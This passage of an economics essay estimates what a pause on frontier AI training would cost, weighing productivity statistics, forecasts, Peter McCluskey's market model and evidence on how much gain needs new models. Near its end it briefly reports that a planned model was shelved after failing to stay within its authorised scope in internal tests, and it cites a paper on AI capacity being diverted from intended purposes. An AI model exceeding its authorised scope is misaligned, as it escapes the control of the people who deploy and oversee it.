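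The projections above try to estimate a separate effect, the productivity gained from using AI. This gain is hard to measure even when it exists. If a translator uses AI to work twice as fast and halves her prices, her revenue stays the same, and a statistician who infers output from revenue may record no gain. In other industries, the gain appears in the statistics for the wrong industry, such as when a bank's AI makes its business customers more productive.

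GDP also leaves out most of the value of free services, because nobody pays for them. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that value for generative AI by asking Americans how much money they would want for giving it up for a month. The average was 98 dollars. Over 12 months and about 82 million users, that comes to some 97 billion dollars for 2024, or a third of a percent of American GDP. People may say one amount in a survey and accept another in practice, and the number of users has grown a lot since then. Even so, the estimate is large enough to be significant in comparison with Acemoglu's.

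### What the national statistics show

American output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026 and was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, according to official figures released on 5 November and reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Growth has averaged 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. Even if AI had caused the whole difference, it would be adding 0.7 percentage points a year.

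Generative AI can't have caused all of the pickup in productivity growth, because ChatGPT came out three years into that period. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023, when hardly any firms had put generative AI to serious use. In a Federal Reserve staff paper (number 2026-074), Carollo and colleagues likewise attribute the recent pickup mostly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Productivity growth has also slowed as more firms have adopted AI, from 3.2 percent in 2024 to 2.3 percent in 2025, according to revised official figures reported in *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, an article in the Polish financial daily Parkiet.

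The timing is suggestive but not conclusive, because the original causes may have faded while AI took over some of their role. If so, productivity growth in industries that use AI heavily should have risen relative to the rest. Soto and colleagues found that industries more exposed to AI do have faster productivity growth, but that this pattern has been fairly stable over time. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Cakir Melek and Miller (2026) found that industries with higher AI adoption grew faster, but that adoption explained little of the national pickup, most of which came from a small set of industries.

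Writing in Social Europe, Carl Benedikt Frey cites a much lower figure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which adjusts for firms working people and machines harder in a boom. Adjusted productivity grew only 0.2 percent over the year to the end of 2025, while the headline figure for the last quarter was an annual rate of 1.8 percent. The adjustment is sensible, but Frey compares a single quarter with a full year. The bank is also best known for adjusting total factor productivity, which normally grows more slowly than labour productivity because it excludes the gains from new equipment. If his figure comes from that series, the gap between the two numbers overstates the effect of the adjustment.

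Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, gives the harshest verdict. On 24 October 2026 he wrote that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech" (quoted in PYMNTS, *Apollo Says AI Has Shown ‘Zero’ Payoff Outside Tech*, 2026). He noted that revenue per worker was rising at seven giant technology companies but flat at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500 share index. He made a similar point about profit margins in an earlier note, *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff* (Slok, 2026).

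Slok's figures are good evidence that most large companies have not become more profitable through AI, but weaker evidence about productivity. Competition can force firms to pass their savings on to customers, in which case the country gains and margins stay flat. Margins in health care have halved since 2015, and most of the causes must be unrelated to chatbots. The rise at the technology companies is ambiguous too, because Nvidia's revenue per worker goes up when it sells more chips, whether or not its customers use them well. In a survey reported by PYMNTS, 89 percent of executives said they used AI agents somewhere in the business, but only 2 percent would let agents run routine work on their own, which suggests a simple reason for the small payoff.

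Some economists do see an effect. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, had found no trace of AI in the national data, but changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the data. Researchers working with the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis asked workers how much time generative AI saved them. In late 2025 they put the savings at about 1.6 percent of all working hours, which could have raised labour productivity by up to 1.3 percent since ChatGPT appeared, or roughly 0.4 points a year. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* observes that some estimates of this kind assume people put all the time they save to productive use. The true gain is therefore probably smaller.

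An effect of a few tenths of a point would be almost undetectable in the official data. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first put productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 1.4 percent, and in November the bureau raised it to 2.1. That routine revision raised the level of productivity by about 0.17 percent, more than two years' worth of the gain Acemoglu projects. A very large effect would be easier to detect. If AI had already been adding 1.5 points a year, productivity would have grown by only 0.6 percent over the past year without it, far below the rate before the pandemic.

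The data may also understate the early gains from AI. When a firm's staff spend months redesigning their work around a new technology, the statistics include their hours but mostly leave out the value of the new procedures. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson use this to explain the productivity paradox, and call the dip and later climb in measured productivity a J-curve. With computers, the climb came in the late 1990s, decades after businesses began buying them. Syverson (2026) thinks AI is plausibly the next such technology, but leaves open how large any acceleration would be and how long it would last. The J-curve can explain why a gain is delayed, but a technology that never produces one would also look disappointing in its first years.

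### If AI replaced most labour

Matthew Barnett's claim that AI could raise growth at least tenfold comes from models in which people no longer do most of the work. In an ordinary economy, savings can buy more machines but not more workers, so each extra machine adds less output than the one before. Long-run growth then depends on slow improvements in technology. If AI can do any job, savings can also buy more labor.

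Suppose the hardware for one AI worker costs 10,000 dollars, lasts three years and produces 50,000 dollars of output a year, and its owner spends a fifth of that output on more hardware. Each AI worker then pays for another one every year while a third of the existing ones wear out, so the workforce grows by about 67 percent a year. Some of the new workers could do research. If their discoveries make hardware cheaper or more productive, each doubling of the workforce takes less time than the last, and growth keeps accelerating until it reaches a physical limit such as energy.

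These made-up numbers assume that there is always something useful for the next AI worker to do. If some tasks still need people, AI's output piles up in front of them, as code piled up in front of human reviewers. Economists model this by assuming that cheap tasks are a poor substitute for expensive ones. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, a common assumption and a less severe one than the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software, the result is:

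output compared with today = 1 / (1 − share of tasks × cost saving)

The denominator contains the same product that Acemoglu calculated. The table shows the results for his saving and for a saving of 100 percent, where AI does the affected tasks at no cost.

| Share of tasks affected | Output if they cost 14.4% less | Output if they cost nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 1.007 | 1.05 |
| 25% | 1.04 | 1.33 |
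| 50% | 1.08 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.15 | 10 |
| 99% | 1.17 | 100 |

If AI did a quarter of all tasks for free, the economy would be a third larger, because the other three quarters would cost as much as before. Output would rise further if the workers AI replaced moved to the remaining tasks. In the simplest version, where labour is the only input, output would be 1.78 times its original level instead of 1.33 times. Either way, enormous gains require AI to do nearly all tasks. Going from 90 to 99 percent of tasks multiplies output by ten, the same factor as automating the first 90 percent.

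Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call the tasks that hold output back "weak links", and the history of American farming gives their idea some support. The share of American workers who farm fell from about 40 percent in 1900 to less than 2 percent now. As machines made food cheaper, people spent a much smaller share of their income on it, and further improvements in farming then added little to national output. Income per person kept growing at around 2 percent a year throughout.

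Believers in explosive growth can reply that farm machinery could never have learned the jobs farmers moved into, whereas sufficiently general AI could. That is fair, but only for AI that can also build houses, care for toddlers and take legal responsibility for its mistakes. Bottlenecks seem the safer assumption for the next several years. They also make it hard to rule out an explosion from the statistics so far. In the table, output only doubles when AI does half of all tasks for free. Spread over twenty years, that doubling would add about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth. This would be extraordinary by modern standards but far short of a tenfold increase, even if AI were about to take over the remaining tasks.

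## Estimates of what a pause would cost the economy

Few people have tried to estimate the cost of a pause. No government, central bank or academic economist appears to have published an estimate, even since Amodei's September essay. The Federal Reserve economists Carollo and colleagues document the investment boom but do not cover AI's future effects on productivity and jobs. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an academic paper from October 2026, models how pauses affect risk, but not how they affect output. When Charlie_Guthmann asked for an estimate in September, Peter McCluskey, an investor, had already published one in May on his blog, Bayesian Investor. His model has many parts, and the formula *a* × *d* × *T* is a useful check on it.

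### The formula with numbers in it

Goldman Sachs projected that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to growth. If that is right, and half of AI's future gains need new frontier training, a two-year pause would leave output 1.5 percent lower (1.5 × 0.5 × 2). In an economy that produces 30 trillion dollars a year, roughly the size of the American one, that is a loss of 450 billion dollars in every later year, or about 1,300 dollars per American. The pause itself would cost another 450 billion dollars in total, as the gap grows over the two years.

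The table repeats the calculation for Acemoglu's estimate, which comes to about 0.07 points a year, and for the 10 points or more that some AI executives expect. The last column assumes that only a tenth of the gains need new training.

| Points AI adds each year (*a*) | Yearly loss if *d* = 0.5 | Yearly loss if *d* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 21 billion dollars | 4.2 billion dollars |
| 1.5 | 450 billion dollars | 90 billion dollars |
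| 10 | 3 trillion dollars | 600 billion dollars |

The loss is 143 times as large in the bottom row as in the top one, while the two columns differ only by a factor of five. Even the full range of *d*, from 0.1 to 1, spans only a factor of ten, as does the range from a one-year pause to a ten-year one. So *a* matters most by a wide margin. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) finds that published forecasts of AI's addition to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percent, which is even wider than the range in the table.

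Two recent forecasts are close to the middle row. In *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the Harvard economist Jason Furman says he expects American productivity growth to rise from 1.5 percent a year to around 2.5 percent. *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year* (Ma, 2026) reports that Vicky Redwood of the research firm Capital Economics also expects AI to add about 1 percent a year for several years. If AI added one percentage point a year and *d* were one half, the loss would be 300 billion dollars.

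In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, although they are very optimistic about what AI will be able to do. They find 4 to 5 percent more reasonable. If the economy would grow by 2 percent without AI, then AI would add 2 to 3 percentage points, and a pause would cost 600 to 900 billion dollars a year.

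There is an argument for the bottom row too. In a paper on the website of the National Bureau of Economic Research, Wachter uses the amount companies are investing in AI to calculate the productivity boom that would let them break even. Productivity would have to rise in the near term by a factor of roughly 2.7. If that took ten years, productivity would grow by a little over 10 percent a year. But this shows what investors would need to believe, and they could be wrong. Redwood calculates that AI companies' yearly revenue from outside customers would have to grow tenfold by 2030 to justify the planned spending, and she doubts that it will.

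The rows and columns aren't independent. Acemoglu based his figure on tasks that models from 2023 or earlier could already help with, so little of that gain should need new training, and the loss in the top row is probably nearer 4 billion dollars than 21 billion. An extra 10 points a year would almost certainly take much better AI than today's, so *d* would be close to 1 and the loss in the bottom row would be about 6 trillion dollars a year, or somewhat less after allowing for compounding. The middle column therefore probably overstates the loss from a pause if AI's gains are small and understates it if they are transformative.

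### McCluskey's two-year pause

In McCluskey's scenario, governments conclude in late 2027 that AI is a little more dangerous than nuclear weapons. For two years from the start of 2028, an international agency restricts data centres above a threshold that roughly matches the best AI released in 2026. During this pause, capabilities improve at a fifth of their normal speed. Spending on training falls by 90 percent, though some of the idle computing power goes to inference at lower prices. After the pause, regulation holds progress to half its unregulated rate.

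In his central case the S&P 500 immediately falls by 27.8 percent, which wipes out 20 trillion dollars of market value, and it is still down 17.6 percent after a year. Chip makers lose 56 percent at first and the companies that build frontier models lose 69 percent. The forgone AI revenue to 2040 has a present value of about 112 trillion dollars. (Present value is what a future sum is worth today, after discounting for the wait.)

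Very little of that revenue would go missing during the pause itself. The table gives some of the years in the model.

| Year | AI revenue without a pause (trillion dollars) | With the pause | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2029 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2032 | 9.3 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| 2035 | 32.4 | 7.4 | 25.0 |
| 2040 | 200.6 | 26.0 | 174.6 |

Before discounting, the gaps from 2028 to 2040 total about 543 trillion dollars. The two years of the pause account for 1.8 trillion, or 0.3 percent, and the last three years account for 70 percent. By 2040, AI revenue without a pause would be larger than today's world GDP. This follows from McCluskey's assumption that GDP growth would climb to 30 percent a year by then. He uses that assumption to represent market expectations in 2028, not his own forecast, though he considers growth that fast or faster a real possibility.

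The pause leaves revenue in 2029 at half of what it would otherwise have been. If revenue then grew at the same rates as without a pause, it would stay at about half, and the total gap would be roughly 326 trillion dollars, or about 60 percent of the model's headline figure. The other 40 percent comes from the slower growth that McCluskey assumes after 2029, which is a cost of the later regulation. The headline figure would therefore be much too high if a government paused for two years and then lifted every restriction.

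The industry's lag behind its old path might also shrink. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, computing power keeps growing while a lab waits, so the lab moves faster afterwards and a one-year pause delays it by less than a year. If the industry had caught up to within one year of its old path by 2040, the gap in 2040 would be 57 trillion dollars instead of 175 trillion. In McCluskey's scenario, the industry has less chance to catch up because regulators are still holding it back.

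The stock market results depend surprisingly little on the details of the pause. Raising training dependence, which McCluskey also uses as a variable, from 0.25 to 0.8 would more than triple the loss in the *a* × *d* × *T* formula, but in his model it increases the immediate fall in the S&P 500 only from 22.2 to 31.2 percent. The length of the pause matters even less, with the index falling 27.5 percent for a one-year pause and 29.6 percent for a four-year one. Most of the fall must therefore come from effects that any such pause has in this model, such as the collapse in training budgets, a spell of panic selling and the regulation that follows. Investors may really react this way, but the results are little help in estimating how much more a longer pause would cost.

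The model's printed results include an "implied AI sector market cap loss" of 839.51 trillion dollars, which can't be right as labelled. The AI companies in the model are worth a combined 37 trillion dollars before the pause, and shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. The figure is 7.5 times the present value of the forgone revenue, so the program probably multiplies that value by a price-to-sales ratio. Investors apply such a ratio to a single year's sales to estimate a company's whole value, including later years. The present value already includes later years, so multiplying it by 7.5 counts them repeatedly. The 20 trillion dollar fall in market value, printed a few lines below, evidently comes from a separate calculation.

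McCluskey calls some of his assumptions fairly arbitrary. He built the model partly out of concern for his own investments, and he disclosed that shares in the memory-chip maker Micron made up about a third of his net worth. But he also expects to support a pause by the time one is politically feasible and has donated to groups that prepare for one, so his interests don't clearly favor one side.

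### Share prices and welfare

Only part of a 20 trillion dollar fall in share prices would be a loss to society. A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so its price drops when investors expect the company to produce less, which is a real loss, but also when they expect customers to pay less for the same thing. If training stops and the owners of idle chips rent them out cheaply for inference, users gain at shareholders' expense. Prices also drop when investors are frightened. In McCluskey's model, companies outside AI lose 12 percent of their value at once and regain nearly all of it within a year. They account for 4 of the 20 trillion dollars, even though their prospects have hardly changed.

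Share prices can also understate the loss. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators capture about 2 percent of the value of their innovations, and that most of the rest goes to customers. If a pause delays a drug, the manufacturer's share price reflects the missing sales but not the years of life patients lose.

Investors' gains from AI may come with a cost to everyone else. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models owners who install AI capacity even though some of it may be diverted from its intended purposes. In its numerical example, owners add capacity until one more unit both costs and earns them 0.200, but that unit benefits society by only 0.141. Cutting capacity by up to 14 percent makes people better off, while deeper cuts do harm. Shareholders would presumably dislike even the beneficial cut. The numbers are only illustrative, and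 in a version with two sectors, more capacity than owners choose can be better for society. But the example shows why a policy could lower the value of AI companies and still raise welfare.

On 14 September 2026, the first trading day after Amodei's essay on restraint, Nvidia fell 3 percent, AMD 4 percent and Intel 6 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). If a pause would cut the value of chip makers by 56 percent, as in McCluskey's model, Nvidia's fall would mean that investors thought a pause had become about five percentage points more likely. They may instead have expected a milder slowdown, and Altman had also unsettled them that weekend by ruling out a stock market listing for OpenAI this year. Analysts told the newspaper that current models could keep serving customers during a pause. The asset manager Invesco's *Are we slowing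 down AI progress?* makes the same point and adds that today's best capabilities will become cheaper. However, Invesco sells funds that hold such shares, so it has some reason to calm its clients.

### If the investment boom ends

A pause could also hurt the economy by ending a construction boom. This cost is separate from the productivity that *a* × *d* × *T* measures. It arises when builders, suppliers and shareholders cut back faster than other industries can expand, and it fades as those people and resources move to other uses.

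Estimates of how much current American growth comes from AI investment differ by a factor of about three. NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk* reports that Bloomberg's economists think it accounted for half of the past year's roughly 2 percent growth, or about one percentage point. *AI引发的经济放缓阴影*, a Chinese-language column by the economist Dambisa Moyo, cites JPMorgan's estimate of a fifth, or half a point. Redwood's figure for last year is 0.3 points. Much of the disagreement is probably about whether to subtract imported chips.

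These contributions depend on investment growing. The largest cloud companies are spending about 800 billion dollars this year, twice as much as last year. If their spending stayed at that level, AI investment would stop adding to growth. It would subtract from growth only if spending fell.

Capital Economics expects such a decline even without a pause. Ma reports that Redwood forecasts slower growth in AI investment in 2027 and a fall of around 10 percent in 2028. The slowdown would take 0.3 points off American growth, and the decline might take another 0.1 percent off GDP. She also expects the S&P 500 to end 2027 about 12 percent below its early November level, which would reduce GDP by about 0.4 percent as shareholders spend less. Overall, she expects slower growth in 2028 "but not a major downturn".

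Her colleague Stephen Brown gives several reasons in EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). Data centres take years to build, so work on the current ones would continue for a while. Much of the hardware comes from abroad, and technology companies have hired few people they could now lay off. Neil Shearing, the firm's chief economist, adds that American factories made more of the equipment in the dot-com boom than they do now, and that banks had borrowed far more heavily before the housing crash. He expects Taiwan and South Korea, which make the hardware, to suffer more. Shearing estimates that AI has added only 0.1 to 0.2 percent to GDP in the UK and the euro zone over the past year, so a pullback would cost them less.

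Brown's forecast assumes that demand for AI services stays firm. This could hold during a pause that allowed inference, since customers would still need data centres to run existing models, but it would not hold if the pause made countries switch off their chips.

The economist Menzie Chinn also thinks that an end to the boom could have little net effect on GDP, because imports would fall along with investment. In Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), he worries more about share prices, and cites research finding that Americans spend about 2.7 cents less a year for each dollar of share wealth they lose. He considers a fall of about $3 trillion, which at that rate would reduce spending by $81 billion a year. Consumption has been growing by 2.5 percent a year, so he doesn't expect this alone to make the economy shrink, though he warns that disorderly markets could make things worse.

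McCluskey's 20-trillion-dollar fall in share wealth is almost seven times as large. At 2.7 cents per dollar lost, it would cut spending by 540 billion dollars a year, or 1.8 percent of a 30-trillion-dollar economy. Scaling up Redwood's estimate gives about half that. Either cut could push a slowly growing economy into recession, especially if investment fell steeply in the same months. The forecasts of a soft landing describe a gradual adjustment, so they are little reassurance about an abrupt pause that markets did not expect.

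In *After the Bubble Bursts*, Paul Krugman argues that if AI is a bubble, its bursting "will almost surely cause a recession" even without regulation, probably a worse one than followed the 1990s technology boom. He expects unemployment to stay high for several years afterwards, as it has after earlier bubbles. Wall Street forecasters expect a much milder slowdown, with US growth of 1.9 to 2.5 percent in 2027, down from 2.6 percent this year, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades*. But they also name a plunge in AI share prices as a danger.

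If the AI boom is going to end anyway, the cost of a pause is only the cost of ending it sooner or more suddenly. McCluskey excludes this possibility by assuming that share prices before the pause are not a bubble. Torsten Slok of Apollo thinks the Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly technology companies, could fall by as much as 50 percent if AI spending doesn't pay off. After such a crash, there would be much less market value for a pause to destroy.

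How much the recession matters compared with the lost productivity depends on *a*. A recession that left output 1 percent short for one year would cost $300 billion. On Acemoglu's estimate, that is as much as 14 years of lost productivity gains, so the recession would make up most of the economic cost of a pause for a long time. But if AI adds as little as he thinks, the companies building data centres are unlikely to earn their money back, and the boom will probably end even without a pause. On Goldman Sachs's estimate, the recession would cost less than one year of lost productivity gains, and the economy would keep missing those gains every year after that.

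## How much of the gain depends on new frontier models

Anyone who estimates the benefits lost to a pause has to choose a value for training dependence, the share of AI's future benefits that requires training new frontier models. Nobody has measured this share, so estimates rely on indirect evidence.

### How much existing AI goes unused

People who think the gains depend little on new frontier models usually start with how little firms do with the AI they already have. According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, 39.2 percent of employed Americans in the second quarter of 2026 had used generative AI for work in the past week. By the workers' own estimates, it assisted 6.3 percent of all working hours and saved 2.2 percent. AI use is also limited within jobs. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that more than 40 percent of job tasks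 are done with AI by at least a fifth of the people who do them, but less than 3 percent are done with AI by at least half.

Between 17 and 20 percent of American firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, the share is 18 percent when all firms count equally and 32 percent when they are weighted by number of employees.

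As a rough estimate, now-obsolete models from 2023 or earlier would save about 5.4 percent of working hours if everyone got Acemoglu's 27 percent labour saving on all of the 19.9 percent of tasks he counted as exposed. Americans report saving 2.2 percent, up from 1.6 percent in late 2024. At that pace, they would need roughly another nine years to get the full benefit of those older models.

Firms also seem to adopt AI at about the pace they planned, even when stronger models come out. According to TechInformed, just over 20 percent of firms in late 2025 expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were using it in the second quarter of 2026. Several stronger models came out in between.

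But low use doesn't prove that better models would add little. A firm may leave a model unused because nobody has had time to set it up, or because the model makes too many mistakes for the job. Either reason could explain why Rajan's bank has no chatbot that can sort out a funds transfer. In the near term, a pause would hold the bank back only if it needs a more accurate model. The surveys don't show which reason applies. The nine-year figure has the same weakness, because models were improving while the time savings grew. If better models caused part of that growth, the savings would grow more slowly during a pause.

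### Cheaper capability and better tools

The AI capabilities that already exist also become cheaper. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that the price of using a model as capable as the best of 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold. A job that cost $100 then would cost 10 cents now, so firms can afford to use AI for work that wasn't worth the price before.

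The fall in prices is weaker evidence than it seems that the gains depend little on new frontier models. Better chips and software account for some of the fall, but much of it comes from newer, smaller models that developers trained to match the old large ones. Under a ceiling on training compute, developers could keep training small models, and prices would probably keep falling. Under a hardwired pause, with chips that can't train anything, only the savings from hardware and software would continue.

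Developers can also improve a model without training a new one. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques such as giving a model a web browser, writing better prompts, or having it produce several answers and pick the best. Most of the techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training. The gains were measured on selected tests, and no one knows how far they add up when the techniques are combined. Still, they suggest that existing models would become considerably more useful during a pause on training new ones.

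### What the rush to new models shows

The best evidence that the gain depends heavily on new frontier models is the growth in the length of tasks they can complete. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. It was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, though METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Better tools could have lengthened GPT-4's horizon, but hardly to two working days. The tasks are mostly in software, and a longer horizon doesn't by itself produce an economic or scientific gain. Still, an employer can't hand a two-day job to an old model, however much the employer spends.

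Model developers' revenue has risen as they have released new models. Demirer and Fradkin's team cite an estimate that businesses' yearly spending on direct access to models rose from 3.5 billion dollars at the start of 2025 to 8.4 billion by the middle of the year. Carollo and colleagues found that by 2026 model developers accounted for a noticeable fraction of the American software industry's output. This growth is weak evidence that new models increase revenue, because companies now release them so often that any growing revenue would appear to rise with successive releases. Revenue would also rise if more firms started using older models.

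Users abandon old models quickly. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy access to hundreds of models, the ten most popular models in December 2025 together had a fifth of the market four months earlier and didn't exist ten months earlier. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), a preliminary study of the same marketplace, found that use of a new model settles down within weeks of its release.

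Some of those users have no choice, because a program that relies on a retired model stops working. Providers now shut models down after 6 to 12 months instead of 18 to 24, according to trackers cited in *When the Model Retires* (2026). Old versions last longer when nobody can withdraw them. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that customers were still using Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight Chinese model, after several successors had come out.

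Even voluntary switching is weak evidence of how much better a new model is, because almost everyone will take an upgrade offered at the same price, whether it is worth $5 or $1,000 a year to them.

Little of the new demand seems to come from customers switching suppliers. At a workshop summarised in MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, economists reported that a new model rarely draws users from rival companies. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet, for example, mostly drew users from older versions, so the new value is only the improvement from one version to the next. Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 grew without immediately taking use from other models, which looks more like new value. But both were fast, cheap models, so their success is better evidence for the value of low prices than for the value of frontier training.

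Most AI use involves models well behind the frontier. Demirer and colleagues ranked the text that models processed by the capability of the model used, and even the model at the 90th percentile was far less capable than the best available. Programmers stay close to the frontier, while people who want translation or role-play use much weaker models. This is evidence that the gain depends little on new frontier models, although a small amount of frontier use can still be worth a great deal. The models people use are also improving. The median capability score of models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, according to a passage from the published version of the study that asator quotes in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. So most people use models roughly as capable as earlier frontier models, and a pause would affect them after a delay.

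### The open-weight lag

Comparing open-weight and closed models is another way to estimate what the newest capability is worth. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that in mid-2025 open-weight models reached about 90 percent of the performance of closed models and cost 23 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with $1.86 for closed models. Closed models still handled about 80 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter, which the paper attributes partly to the cost of switching. By July 2026 the closed models of the four leading American companies had only 23 percent of OpenRouter's traffic, though their total use had grown.

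Many developers evidently decided that the last bit of capability wasn't worth eight times the price. But developers on OpenRouter are unusually willing to shop around. Carollo and colleagues cite a March 2026 poll in which, among American consumers who used AI, fewer than 6 percent used open models.

The lag also limits what the US would lose by pausing alone. Rajan points out in Mint that Chinese models have stayed only a few months behind the leading American ones, so American customers could soon have bought better models from China. Progress might slow after that, because followers learn partly by training on the leaders' output. An international pause would stop the followers too, so the lag would no longer limit the loss.

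### Cases that come near an experiment

The best measurements come from two experiments by Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, reported in two papers titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. Merali (2024) randomly assigned 300 professional translators to use one of 13 models or none. Each tenfold increase in a model's training compute made them 12.3 percent faster. Merali (2025) did the same with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. People with a model earned 81 percent more base pay per minute than people without one, mainly because they finished sooner. Each year of progress in the models reduced the time per task by 8 percent.

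These results allow a rough estimate of how much of the gain depends on new models. An 8 percent time saving each year makes people 8.7 percent faster each year, or 18 percent faster over two years. Someone who first takes up AI during a two-year pause still gets the 81 percent gain. Without the pause, this person's gain would be 1.81 × 1.18 − 1, or 114 percent, so a little under 30 percent of it depends on new models. For someone who already gets everything possible out of an existing model, all further gain depends on new ones.

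The 8 percent is probably too high for these tasks. Merali's calculation treats people without AI as if they had a model released in November 2022, so it counts some of the advantage of having any model as progress between models. But the tasks took only about 26 minutes and participants used a plain chatbot, so the results may understate the value of newer models that can work alone for hours. The quality of what people produced with AI didn't improve from one generation to the next, although the quality of the models' unaided work did. If the people are limiting the quality, better models will add value mainly in jobs they do without people.

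Italy provides an older natural experiment. On 1 April 2023 its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for most of the month over privacy concerns. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared programmers in Italy with programmers in Austria, France and Spain, using a sample of more than 36,000, over the four working days before and after the ban. Total output did not change significantly. Less experienced programmers produced more, perhaps because they spent less time on wrong answers, while experienced ones closed slightly fewer reported problems. *Beyond Code* (2025) also studied the ban but found an immediate 8.7 percent fall in Italian users' productivity.

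Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that during the ban, shares in Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI did about 9 percent worse than shares in those with less. That gap is far too large to be the effect of a few weeks without a chatbot. If a company's shares are worth 15 years of profits, losing a whole month's profit would reduce their value by only about 0.6 percent. Investors may have feared much longer restrictions, or something else may have hurt the same companies.

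None of these studies measures the cost of a pause. Italy blocked a model people were already using, which a pause on training would not do. Those people also still had alternatives, including GitHub Copilot, and searches for software that gets around such blocks jumped within days.

### Fable 5 and GPT-6.1 Astra

The suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 comes closer, because its users lost only the newest model. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026. Three days later a US export-control directive forced the company to withdraw it for 19 days. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, compared 297 developers who had started using Fable 5 with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. During the suspension most of the 297 fell back on Opus 4.8, which had scored about 11 points lower than Fable 5 on a standard test of software repairs.

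With access to Fable 5, the share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher, with a margin of error from −1.4 to +4.3. The developers opened about as many pull requests a day during the suspension (5.0) as before Fable 5's release (4.8) and after its return (5.2). In this case, the measured effect on users was too small to distinguish from zero.

That is some evidence that the gain depends little on new frontier models, but the merge rate had little room to rise. More than 90 percent of the Fable 5 users' pull requests were already getting merged, and in a sample of 2,019 of them, developers had merged their own 95 percent of the time. Hua did not measure time saved or how well the code worked for its users. The developers had also had Fable 5 for only three days, too short to start projects that Opus 4.8 couldn't handle. Hua thinks developers mostly give AI tasks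 that the older model can already do, which may be true, but they could start handing over harder tasks once they trust a new model.

When Fable 5 came back, it accounted for 27 percent of the developers' pull requests that named a model or carried a Claude label, down from 82 percent before the suspension. The service had changed, so the drop isn't good evidence that the developers could do without the model. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports a new safety filter that could block harmless programming tasks, and a temporary cap on how much of a subscription people could use on the model. Anthropic also planned to charge separately for Fable 5 from 8 July, but postponed this after complaints, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026).

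Hua also studied ordinary upgrades, in which developers moved to a new model by choice. In five of them, the merge rate fell by an average of 0.9 points. Across six, developers who switched merged 2.4 percent more pull requests a week than those who did not, with a margin of error from −4.9 to +10.2 percent. These results are compatible with Merali's. Anthropic upgraded Opus five times between February and September 2026. If people got 8.7 percent faster each year, each of those upgrades would contribute about 1 percent, which is well inside Hua's margin of error. Missing gains too small to detect in a study of a single upgrade could still add up to a substantial loss over a long pause.

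The gains from an upgrade also vary by field. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), Fable 5 did about as well on written business cases as Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model from February.

Nobody appears to have measured what users lost when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the company made the decision after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. The loss would be hard to measure because no users ever had the model, so researchers can't compare them with an earlier period or with a group that had access.

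### Why dependence rises with the length of a pause

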